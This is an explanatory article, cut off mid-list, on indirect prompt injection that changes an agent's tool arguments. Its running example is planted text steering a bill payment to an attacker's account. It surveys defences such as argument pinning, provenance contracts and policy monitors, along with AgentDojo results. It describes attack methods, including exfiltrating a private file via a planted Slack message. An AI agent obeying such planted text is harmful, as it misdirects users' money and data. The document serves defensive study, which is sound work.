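# Prompt injection through tool arguments, and what argument pinning can and cannot prevent

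## How text an agent reads ends up in its tool calls

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act, such as by sending an email, moving money or writing a file. The model produces only text. When that text contains a request to use one of the available functions, or *tools*, a surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model. Strangers wrote much of the returned material, which includes web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. *Prompt injection* through this material means planting text in it to change what the agent does.

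Planted text can make an agent call a tool that the task doesn't need, such as one that sends an email. It can also change only a value that the agent passes to the right tool, so that a payment the user asked for goes to the wrong account. The second attack is harder to catch because the user expects a payment.

### The agent loop

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill file.

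Before any of this starts, the developer has to describe the tools. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, a definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts. An *argument* is one value passed to a tool. A payment tool might have the name `send_money` and take two arguments, a recipient and an amount. Then the loop runs:

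1. The application sends the model the tool descriptions and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a *tool call*, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and its arguments. The first call here would read the bill file.
3. The application extracts the name and arguments from the output and runs the function.
4. The application appends the result, in this case the text of the bill, to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model.
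5. The model outputs the next call, `send_money` with the recipient from the bill and the amount of 100. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no call in it.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Argument pinning (fixing a value or its permitted source beforehand) and per-call verdicts (allowing, blocking or escalating each call) both act after the model proposes a call and before the call is executed. But for some tools, including web search, Anthropic controls this stage because it runs the loop on its own servers, and the developer usually sees the calls only after they have run.

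The user in the example never typed an account number. It went from the file into the model's input, and from there into the recipient argument. The agent must be able to carry values along this path to do the task, and an attacker needs only the same path. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the user has permitted the agent to let what it reads determine what it does. They found that many defences and benchmarks largely overlook these tasks.

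### One sequence of tokens

The developer's code keeps the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions, the user's request and the tool results in separate fields. Most of that structure is gone by the time the model gets its input. Anthropic's interface, for instance, merges the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into a single system prompt.

OpenAI (2025) documents the last stage of the process for its gpt-oss models. In its example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model calls a weather tool, and the tool returns a report that it is sunny. The software writes these messages as one string. Each message has a special opening marker, a header naming its role, the content, and a closing marker. The software then converts the string into a list of integers called tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the list so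 far. The weather tool's output comes after the developer's instructions in the same list.

The markers carry information the model can use to rank conflicting instructions. OpenAI's order of precedence, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant and tool, so text from a tool should lose to everything else. But the model applies this order because of its training, whereas an operating system enforces a file permission whatever the file contains. According to Wang and colleagues, this leaves the model vulnerable because it processes its context as one continuous sequence despite the delimiters, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that injected text takes on the model's internal representation of the role it imitates. Experiments will have to show how well models can learn to separate instructions from data.

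When the model writes the recipient argument, its input contains the request, the bill and whatever else the agent has read. If the agent has read a message with a different account number, that number is in the input too.

### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model, trying to override or extract the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*. They coined the term *indirect* prompt injection for attacks in which someone with no access to the system plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it, making the user the victim.

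Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built themselves. Text on a web page could influence Bing Chat even when it was invisible to the person looking at the page. Few systems in early 2023 could do much beyond searching and summarising, but the researchers already noted that retrieved text could control "how and if other APIs are called" (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). That control covers both the choice of tool and the arguments passed to it.

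In the setting Li and colleagues define, the model receives a context *h* at step *t*, made up of the user's request and all earlier calls and results. It then proposes calls of the form (*τ*, *x*), where *τ* is a tool and *x* its arguments. The results of the calls that run form an observation *O*, which the application appends to the context for the next step. The attacker can insert text into parts of *O* that come from untrusted sources, and can do so at several steps, but cannot alter the user's request, the model or the program that controls execution. The attacker can therefore achieve something only through a later call (*τ*, *x*).

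### A different tool, or a different argument

Sometimes the injection changes *τ*. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of a Slack conversation, and a planted message gets the agent to search cloud storage for a private file and email it to an outsider. Summarising a conversation requires neither step, so even a crude list of the tools relevant to the task would expose the attack.

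In the bill-payment case, *τ* stays the same. The user wants $100 to go to BillPay, the recipient in the bill file. A message from another source supplies Mallory's account, and the agent proposes `send_money(Mallory, 100)` instead of `send_money(BillPay, 100)`. This is *argument substitution*, in which the injection keeps the intended tool but changes an argument. Li and colleagues call it within-tool hijacking, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call it parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*.

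Both payment calls are well formed, and in both the model took the recipient from something it had read, as the task required. The calls differ in the recipient's *provenance*, meaning the record of which sources it came from. The user had pointed to the bill file, but nobody had pointed to the message. The planted text doesn't have to look like an order, since a false payment detail in an email or a transaction note may be enough.

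A fixed list of trustworthy sources wouldn't be enough either, because the right source for a fact depends on the task. Wang and colleagues define authority as a relation between a source and a fact: *A*(*r*, *f*) = 1 if source *r* may determine fact *f* for the given task, and 0 otherwise. The bill file may determine the recipient here because the user said so. If the user had written "pay Anna at the account she sends me", the account number should come from a message from Anna rather than from an old bill.

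*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on checking arguments before a tool call runs, defines an argument as *authority-bearing* if changing it can change the call's principal (the party on whose behalf the call acts), recipient, resource or execution authority. The paper sorts the arguments of four common tools as follows.

| Tool | Authority-bearing | Other |
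|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | recipient, attachment | subject, body |
| `create_calendar_event` | participants | date, description |
| `write_file` | path | content |
| `run_query` | endpoint | query |

A *free argument* is one whose value the model may choose, such as the body of an email. Deciding which arguments are free and which are authority-bearing takes judgement. A payment's amount doesn't obviously fit the definition of authority-bearing, yet Li and colleagues protect it as well as the recipient, which seems right because overpaying the correct company is still a loss. Automating this judgement is error-prone. On 150 arguments from six third-party connectors, the inference method in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones.

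### Two older problems

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. The compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

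The compiler was working normally, but one argument, a file name, had a harmful value, and the compiler had the authority to act on it. (The bill example differs in that Tymshare's users were entitled to choose that argument, whereas the sender of a stray message shouldn't be able to choose a payee.) Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to specify which one applied to a given file. He proposed replacing names with *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user without access to the billing file would then have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

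SQL injection is the more familiar comparison. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, the visitor can rewrite the command by typing fragments of SQL. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with empty slots and supplies the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as part of the command.

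In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. Databases are designed to treat commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so no part of its input is guaranteed to be treated only as data. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", and recommends focusing on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

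The SQL comparison has a second weakness when applied to argument substitution. A tool call already resembles a parameterised query, with a fixed function and values in labelled slots, and no payment system will execute an account number as a command. Parameterisation keeps a value from being treated as code, but it does not check whether the value is the one the user wanted. Mallory's account number is valid data, so a database would record the payment to Mallory without any error.

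### AgentDojo and the two metrics

Much of the experimental work uses AgentDojo, a test environment introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same application gives 629 security cases. In one banking pair, which is close to the running example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the attacker's goal is to have money sent to their own account. The researchers place the planted text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an email in the user's inbox. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated application to determine what happened. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might hijack it too. A later version has over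 900 task combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Two metrics recur in this literature. *Attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. *Benign utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is weak. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

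AgentDojo's original cases mostly test whether an attack can make the agent call a tool that the user's task doesn't need. When Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose its tools before reading any untrusted text, the attack success rate fell to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required sending or changing something. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. Li and colleagues, who divided a slightly different set of pairs, counted 524 cross-tool attacks and 85 within-tool attacks, with the within-tool attacks making up about 14% of the total. A defence could fail to stop any of the within-tool attacks in that set and still have a low overall attack success rate.

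Attack success rates from different papers also measure somewhat different things. AgentDojo checks whether the application's final state shows that the attacker's goal was achieved, while Wang and colleagues count a success when the attacker's value appears in a call that runs. Li and colleagues average over six phrasings of the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also picked the most effective of four phrasings for each task, which raised the success rate by about another 10%. A real attacker can try several phrasings too, so an average probably understates the risk.

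## What argument pinning and per-call verdicts check

"Argument pinning" is not a settled term. GitLab, a software development platform, refers to *binding* a tool's arguments. LangChain, a library for building agents, uses the term *injected* arguments, and Li and colleagues use *attested* values. All three terms refer to restricting individual arguments, whereas a per-call verdict, which comes from a rule, another model or a person, applies to the whole call. The two overlap because many systems enforce a pin by blocking calls that don't match it.

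The main sources on these mechanisms are design papers and product documentation, which describe what the mechanisms are meant to do. Determining how well they work requires experiments.

### Values the application supplies

The strictest pins leave the model no choice over an argument's value. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools* describes a tool that stores a user's favourite pets. Its function takes a list of pets and a user ID, and the developer marks the ID with an annotation called `InjectedToolArg`. According to LangChain's *InjectedToolArg*, the library leaves marked arguments out of the schema it sends to the model. When a user writes that they like cats and parrots, the model's call contains only the animals, and the application's own code adds the ID before running the function. Planted text that mentions another user's ID can't change whose list the tool updates,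 because the model's call has no field for an ID. The function still accepts any ID it receives, so the protection depends on the code that supplies it. LangChain's newer `ToolRuntime` parameter passes run-time context to a tool without the annotation.

GitLab's *Add ability to restrict tool arguments to AgentComponent*, a feature proposal, describes its version as "a security mechanism to mitigate impact of prompt injection attacks". The model still sees the field and fills it in, and the software then overwrites the value. GitLab's *feat*, the merge request (a proposed code change) that implements the idea, gives the example of an agent confined to project 42. A malicious prompt steers the agent towards project 999, and the model proposes to read a file called `secret` there. The software detects the mismatch, logs it, replaces 999 with 42 and runs the call.

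The agent therefore looks for `secret` in project 42, because the binding covers the project but not the file name. The call also runs even though the mismatch was a sign that something had gone wrong. That does little harm when the tool only reads. On a payment tool, though, an overwriting pin could turn an unwanted payment to Mallory, the attacker in the bill example, into an unwanted payment to the right company. Blocking the call seems safer for tools that change something.

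GitLab's *Flow Registry Framework v1*, the documentation for a beta version of GitLab's agent workflows, describes a similar feature called tool options. The developer writes a fixed value next to the tool's name in a configuration file, which overrides the model's value. One example sets `internal` to true on the tool that comments on merge requests. The software checks the option names against the tool's schema at the start and raises an error if one doesn't exist, so a misspelt pin isn't silently ignored.

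All of these suit values that the application knows in advance, such as the user's ID or the current project. In the bill example, the application doesn't know the recipient until the agent has read the file, so the pin has to specify beforehand which values are acceptable.

### Values from the request, a source or a set

ToolFence (Li et al.) gives each argument one of three bindings. An *attested* argument must equal a value in the user's request, or in a trusted record that the host application fixed before the agent started. A *derived* argument must appear in a specified field of a specified tool's output during the current session, and the call fails if that tool hasn't run yet. A *free* argument can have any value. In the bill example, the amount would be attested because the user typed $100, and the recipient would be derived because it comes from the file.

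*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets out a finer range of rules. For each environment, a reviewed table lists the tools that change something, their sensitive arguments and a default rule for each argument. When a task begins, a language model called the router reads the request, the table and the user's account details. It identifies the sources the user named and can replace a default rule that doesn't suit the task. The router never reads tool output, so text planted there can't affect its choices. A cautious developer can also restrict the router to tightening the defaults.

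These are ROPE's rules, roughly from the strictest to the loosest:

| Rule | Values that pass |
|---|---|
| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router substitutes a target that the request names (the default for irreversible actions such as deleting a code repository) |
| CONST | One value that the router fixed from the request |
| ONEOF | Any value in a set that the router fixed from the request |
| PROMPT | Values in the request or in the user's own account identity |
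| SOURCED | The same, plus values in content from an authenticated source the user named |
| RECORD | The same as PROMPT, plus values in the user's protected records, such as past orders |
| DEST | Any file path outside the directories for credentials and system files |
| FREE | Any value |

One program labels each piece of tool output with its origin, and another compares the proposed value with the texts that the rule accepts. Neither program uses a model. The value must appear in full and not just as part of a longer string, so `evil.com` doesn't pass if the trusted text contains only `notevil.com`. A list of recipients passes only if every recipient on it does.

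If the user had written "pay Anna at the account she sends me", SOURCED would let the agent use an account number from Anna's email. ROPE identifies her by the sender identity that the email platform has authenticated and ignores any claim in the message about who wrote it, so the agent couldn't use an account number from a stranger's email signed "Anna".

The bill file is harder because the body of a file usually has no authenticated author. ROPE treats the whole file as untrusted even when the user has named it, so it would block payments to BillPay as well as to Mallory. Ma and colleagues describe such a case, in which a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment. ToolFence would accept the payee because the user had pointed to the file.

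ToolFence (Li and colleagues) and ROPE (Ma and colleagues) differ on what a user authorises by naming a file. ToolFence accepts a recipient if the user designated the file as the place to find it. ROPE also requires evidence that nobody else could have written the value. If an attacker had altered the account number in the bill, ToolFence would accept it, whereas ROPE avoids this risk by abandoning the task. Checking origins more carefully wouldn't help, because the real payee and the replacement would both come from the same bill.

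### How ToolFence checks the bill payment

Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model call turns the user's request and the trusted tool descriptions into *capabilities*. Whereas Hardy's capabilities gave access to files, ToolFence's each permit one kind of call and limit its arguments. For the bill, the capability might be

*γ* = (`send_money`, financial, {recipient ↦ derived from the bill file, amount ↦ attested as 100}, *κ* = 1)

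where *κ* is the number of times the agent may use it. (Li and colleagues' own worked example starts with BillPay already fixed as the recipient.) The label "financial" comes from a reviewed list of tools, which overrides whatever the planning model wrote. The planning model therefore can't pass off a payment as a harmless read.

When the agent proposes a call, a program called the monitor checks three things, again without a model:

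1. **Capability match:** a capability exists for this tool and covers every argument in the call.
2. **Value match:** each attested argument equals its fixed value, and each derived argument appears in the output of its declared source.
3. **Budget:** the agent has used the capability fewer than *κ* times.

The monitor also keeps track of the stage the task has reached. Li and colleagues write the whole condition as

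*g*(*c*, *γ*, *μ*) = StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (*κ*<sub>free</sub> > 0)

where *c* is the proposed call, *μ* is the current state and *κ*<sub>free</sub> is the number of uses left. The call runs only if all four parts are true.

`send_money(BillPay, 100)` passes, so the monitor reserves the single permitted use and lets the payment run. `send_money(Mallory, 100)` has the right tool and amount but fails the value match because Mallory's name came from a different source. The monitor stores that name with the other tool output, which can supply a value for a derived argument but can't create a capability. The failed attempt doesn't use any of the budget, so the agent can still pay BillPay.

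If the agent then proposes to pay BillPay again, the call fails because the agent has already used its one permitted payment. A check on values alone would let the payment through, since the tool, recipient and amount are all correct. If the payment system doesn't report whether a payment went through, the monitor keeps the use reserved until the outcome is clear, and restores it only after verifying that no payment happened. Read-only calls and capabilities marked as reusable aren't limited to one use.

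The monitor does not restrict free arguments. If the plan treats an email's body as free, an email to the right person passes the check no matter what the body contains. This is hard to avoid, because the user has often asked the agent to write the text, so there is no approved version to compare it with.

### Verdicts by written rule

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet a condition, such as equalling a value, appearing in a list or matching a text pattern. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason and can try something else, but a rule can make Progent stop the agent or prompt the user instead.

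In their example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes allowing the tools needed for this. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting the recipient to that name. Later the agent reads a message containing planted text, which might lead the model to propose allowing email to an outsider.

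Progent classifies each policy update with a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together. If the new policy allows only calls that the current policy already allows, the update takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

The solver only compares sets of calls, so it can't tell whether a newly narrowed field has the right value or whether an expansion serves the user. The approver judges expansions, and it may be a person, a rule for each tool, or a setting that accepts or refuses everything. Shi and colleagues set it to accept everything in their main experiments, to simulate a careless user. With that setting, monotonic confinement has no practical effect, and the protection comes from whatever policies the model writes.

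*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from an organisation's written policy. A language model turns the policy's clauses into candidate rules, software repairs or rejects the defective ones, and a fixed program enforces those that remain. A rule may forbid a call while some condition holds, or require a condition before the call can run. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer does not count as approval. A confirmation from the user covers one attempt to change something, and the agent has to ask again if that attempt fails.

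For AgentDojo's simulated bank, NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. The account in the bill file is in neither place, so NOMOS refuses the legitimate payment, as ROPE does. Progent's policy is written from the user's request, which doesn't contain the account number, so the policy can't limit the recipient to that account. Yu and colleagues found that Progent could allow a payment to an attacker's account.

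Turning policy into rules is error-prone. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation, and the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. The software repaired that rule by comparing it with the list of tools that could satisfy its condition. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time such a request makes sense. That rule had no structural defect, and only replaying recorded conversations exposed the error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their structural checks can't establish that a rule means the same thing as the original clause.

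### Verdicts by a model or a person

Rules fixed at the start can miss a step that the task later needs. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent has to attach a particular cloud-drive file to an email reply, but the initial plan might leave out the search for the file. ToolFence then has a separate model, the judge, decide whether to grant the missing capability. The judge receives the request and a description of where each argument would have to come from, but not the proposed values. Its instructions are to refuse any capability that would let the agent invent a sensitive argument, and to refuse when in doubt. After an approval, the agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor still checks the values.

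Li and colleagues also describe a judge for individual calls. It receives the proposed arguments, each labelled to show whether its value occurs in the user's request, came from a particular tool or was the model's own. It can also receive up to 400 characters of the source text. For the payment to Mallory, this would give the judge some evidence that the account came from the wrong place. But the source text may contain the injection, and the judge is also a language model, so it might follow it. Ma and colleagues raise this objection against judges that read untrusted content, and ROPE uses no model when it checks a call. Withholding the source text and the values, as ToolFence does for new capabilities, reduces this risk, but the judge then can't assess whether a particular account is the right one, so the monitor has to check it afterwards.

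The third option is to ask a person. In GitLab's workflows, a developer can make the agent pause before each tool call so that the user can approve it, reject it or send it back with comments. The developer or whoever starts the workflow can exempt particular tools. The approval request appears in the interface only if the developer has listed it among the events to display, and one of the documentation's examples omits this step.

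GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three settings that apply across a group or project: Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. If the service that works out these rules fails persistently, the agent gets no tools. The governance page lists Always Allow as the default for a tool with no rule, but GitLab's page on the beta release lists Always Ask as the default for tools that write or delete.

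These settings apply to a whole tool, so a payment to BillPay and a payment to Mallory would trigger the same request for approval, and the user has to notice the difference. In the bill example, the user may never have seen the account number and would have to open the bill to check it. Li and colleagues also note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

### Constraining the call as the model writes it

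Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, intervene before there is a finished call to judge. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which start from masked or random tokens and refine the whole output over many passes, whereas most language models write from left to right. Each pass has four steps:

1. The model estimates how likely each token is at every position in the output.
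2. CoDA takes the likeliest tokens as a provisional draft and finds the parts that the policy covers, such as the tool's name or the recipient.
3. In those parts, CoDA suppresses tokens that don't fit a permitted value.
4. The next pass continues from the adjusted estimates.

In the third step, CoDA aims to find the *y* in *F* that minimises *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*y* ‖ *x̂*), where *x̂* is the model's set of estimates and *F* is the set of estimates that the policy permits. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so CoDA changes the model's output as little as the policy allows.

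A name often takes several tokens, so checking each token position separately isn't enough. If the permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, and the model splits them into "Al-ice" and "B-ob", that check would also permit "Al-ob". CoDA avoids this by storing the complete permitted values in a tree and allowing only the token sequences found there.

With a single permitted recipient, the result resembles GitLab's overwriting. A message that was going to Eve is addressed to Alice instead, and its body may still contain what the model wrote for Eve. CoDA also relies on an external policy to define who is permitted, and Cardei and colleagues claim security only "provided the policy itself is sound".

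### What a correct check guarantees

Let *V*<sub>*p*</sub> be the set of values that a pin approves for argument *p* when the agent proposes a call. If the pin is right and no call can avoid the check, then every call that runs has an approved value for that argument, *x*<sub>*p*</sub> ∈ *V*<sub>*p*</sub>. If the check only compares values, this holds however persuasive the planted text is, because persuading the model doesn't change the comparison. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for the arguments that ROPE restricts by origin. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and tracks the source of every value, relies on similar reasoning.

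The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The pin expresses what the user wants.** A model often writes the pin and can get it wrong. The user can also be mistaken. In one AgentDojo task the request itself gives the attacker's account as that of the user's new landlord, and Li and colleagues describe ToolFence's failure to catch this as an intrinsic limitation.
- **The list of sensitive arguments is complete.** If the list omits an argument, the guarantee doesn't cover it. The inference method in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which missed about a quarter of them, suggests that this is a demanding condition.
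- **The records of origin are accurate.** Nobody can forge the sender identities or write to the records that the check trusts. This includes the agent, whose permitted calls might copy a stranger's text into a trusted record. Ma and colleagues' proof therefore requires that anything a tool writes there was either generated by the platform or passed a rule at least as strict as any that later relies on it.
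- **Every call goes through the check, and the tools behave as described.** A developer can't enforce a pin on the tools that the model's provider runs itself.

Even when all of this holds, the user may never have wanted the call, since an unnecessary action can have an approved recipient. A budget limits how often that can happen but doesn't show that the action was needed. The agent may also have picked the wrong value from several approved ones. Shi and colleagues exclude a related case from Progent's scope, in which an attacker gets an agent to favour one product among options that the user's task allows. The guarantee also doesn't cover free arguments, the agent's written reply to the user, or whether the task is completed. For example, a check that stops a payment to Mallory may also leave BillPay unpaid.

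## What can be proved about checks on calls and on arguments

Checking each argument takes more preparation than checking a call as a whole, because someone has to decide what each argument is for and where its value may come from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks, checking whole calls can't replace checking each argument. The proof uses PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), a monitor that checks every argument before a call runs.

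### PACT's contracts

A contract in PACT gives each of a tool's arguments a role, and the role determines how much trust a value needs. PACT can draft contracts automatically from tool descriptions, using these defaults:

| Role | Typical arguments | Least trust required |
|---|---|---|
| target | recipient, URL, file path, account | USER |
| command | shell command, query that changes data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
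| credential | password, token, API key | TRUSTED |
| content | message body, summary, report | EXTERNAL is acceptable |
| selector | ID, filter, search handle | set for each tool |
| control | flags such as "overwrite" | a conservative default |

Every value has one of four trust levels:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

Constants from the agent's own software are TRUSTED, and values from the user's request are USER. Structured results from internal tools are TOOL_OUTPUT. Web pages, emails and retrieved files are EXTERNAL, because an attacker may have written them.

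For each value *v*, PACT records its origins *O*(*v*), its trust level *τ*(*v*) and its obligations *B*(*v*), which are conditions that still have to be met. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their records:

merge(⟨*O*<sub>1</sub>, *τ*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>1</sub>⟩, ⟨*O*<sub>2</sub>, *τ*<sub>2</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>⟩) = ⟨*O*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *O*<sub>2</sub>, min(*τ*<sub>1</sub>, *τ*<sub>2</sub>), *B*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *B*<sub>2</sub>⟩

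When two values are combined, the result keeps all the origins and obligations of both and takes the lower of the two trust levels. For example, if the agent puts a greeting the user typed in front of a paragraph from a web page, the combined text is EXTERNAL.

Before a call runs, the value *v*<sub>*i*</sub> of each argument must pass three tests:

*τ*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≥ *τ*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>min</sup>,  *O*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>) ∩ *F*<sub>*i*</sub> = ∅,  *B*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>) ∪ *R*<sub>*i*</sub> ⊆ Discharged

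The value must have at least the trust that the contract requires, and none of its origins may be in the forbidden set *F*<sub>*i*</sub>. The agent must also have met all the value's obligations and any others that the contract requires (*R*<sub>*i*</sub>). If any argument fails any of these tests, PACT blocks the whole call.

The test on origins can catch a value that has gained trust by passing through a tool. If an internal tool reformats text from a web page, PACT may label the result TOOL_OUTPUT, one trust level above EXTERNAL. The web page remains among the result's origins, so a later call that forbids that origin still fails.

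With these defaults, PACT would block the payment to BillPay. The account number is EXTERNAL because it comes from a retrieved file, but an account is a target and needs at least USER trust. PACT's most detailed contracts allow an exception when a trusted procedure issues a certificate. The certificate specifies the test that failed, the roles for which the value may be used, and a maximum for its new trust level. For instance, a procedure that looked up the payee in the user's bank records could certify the account as a target with USER trust. The value would keep its old origins, and the agent couldn't use the same certificate to use it as a password.

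### The separation theorem

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and send the summary to a colleague. The agent calls `send_message(recipient, body)`. Normally, the recipient comes from the user and the body comes from the page. If the agent is hijacked, text on the page also sets the recipient.

| Execution | Trust of recipient | Trust of body | Lowest trust in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
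| Ordinary | USER | EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL |
| Hijacked | EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL | EXTERNAL |

Fan and colleagues compare PACT with what they call a *flat* monitor, which labels each tool High or Low. It allows every call to a Low tool and blocks a call to a High tool if any argument's trust is below a single threshold, *τ*<sub>High</sub>.

If `send_message` is Low, the flat monitor allows both executions. If the tool is High, the monitor blocks both because of the body alone when the threshold is above EXTERNAL, and allows both when the threshold is EXTERNAL. A flat monitor must therefore either block the user's legitimate message or let the attacker choose the recipient. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the decision depends only on the lowest trust level in the call, which is the same in both executions.

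PACT requires USER trust for the recipient and accepts EXTERNAL for the body. It allows the ordinary execution and blocks the hijacked one.

The theorem doesn't apply to every per-call verdict. Progent's rules, for example, allow or block a whole call but can test the recipient separately, so a rule restricting the recipient to the colleague's address would distinguish the two executions. A person who read the recipient before approving the message could also distinguish them. PACT itself also returns only one verdict per call. The theorem is a good reason not to ignore the differences between arguments, but not a reason to prefer PACT to other systems that take them into account.

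The same reasoning applies to PACT, which must treat two executions alike if they have the same roles, trust levels, origins and obligations. Like ToolFence and ROPE, it therefore can't tell BillPay's real account number from a false one in the same bill.

### Finer contracts and longer tasks

Not every developer knows enough about a tool to assign roles to its arguments. PACT therefore has four levels of contract:

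- **L0** requires every argument to be TRUSTED, so it blocks even a message that the user dictated in full.
- **L1** applies one threshold to all the arguments.
- **L2** sets a separate requirement for each role.
- **L3** adds the certificates.

In their monotonicity theorem, Fan and colleagues prove that each level allows every call the previous level allowed, and possibly more, without letting a forbidden source set an authority-bearing argument. A developer could therefore start with a crude contract and refine it later. The agent would complete fewer tasks in the meantime but wouldn't be less secure.

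Much of this follows from the definitions, because the theorem covers only "safe" refinements, meaning those that don't let a forbidden source set such an argument. The claim about allowed calls also holds only if L1's threshold is at least as strict as every requirement at L2. If L1 required only USER trust, it would accept a password the user had typed, but L2's default for credentials would reject it.

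Fan and colleagues' other theorem, prefix soundness, deals with agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so a monitor has no complete plan to inspect in advance. They prove that PACT doesn't need one, since its decision on a call depends only on the call, the contract and what has already happened. Later steps can give later values more origins or less trust, but they can't change the record of a value that PACT has already checked.

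This guarantee applies to each call separately. Two payments to an approved payee can each pass PACT's provenance tests even if the user owed only one. ToolFence's budget addresses this problem.

### Whether CaMeL and FIDES check whole calls

Fan and colleagues say that two earlier systems, CaMeL and FIDES, decide on each call as a whole and can't let a message's body depend on a web page while protecting the recipient argument. But Li and colleagues describe CaMeL as attaching tags to individual values. If a system can use such tags to check each argument, the separation theorem doesn't apply to it.

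Both systems use the *dual-LLM pattern*, which keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). The planning model can call tools. A second, *quarantined* model reads the untrusted data and answers questions about it but has no tools. The software can store the answers in variables, so the planner can pass a value to a tool without seeing it.

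*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, introduces CaMeL. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model turns the user's request into a program. For the bill, the program would read the file, use the quarantined model to extract the payee's account and pass the result to `send_money`. A custom interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every call. Text planted in the bill can't add a call to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong account. The policy for recipients then determines whether the payment goes through.

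Li and colleagues are right that CaMeL's tags belong to values. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes the tags the same way, and in its formal model of the tag check, the monitor reads them from a call's arguments. A CaMeL policy can therefore treat the recipient and the body differently.

The same is true of FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and can also record who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, which has the same effect as PACT's merge rule. Only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text that draws on both.

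When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner then has three options:

1. It can pass the variable to another tool unread.
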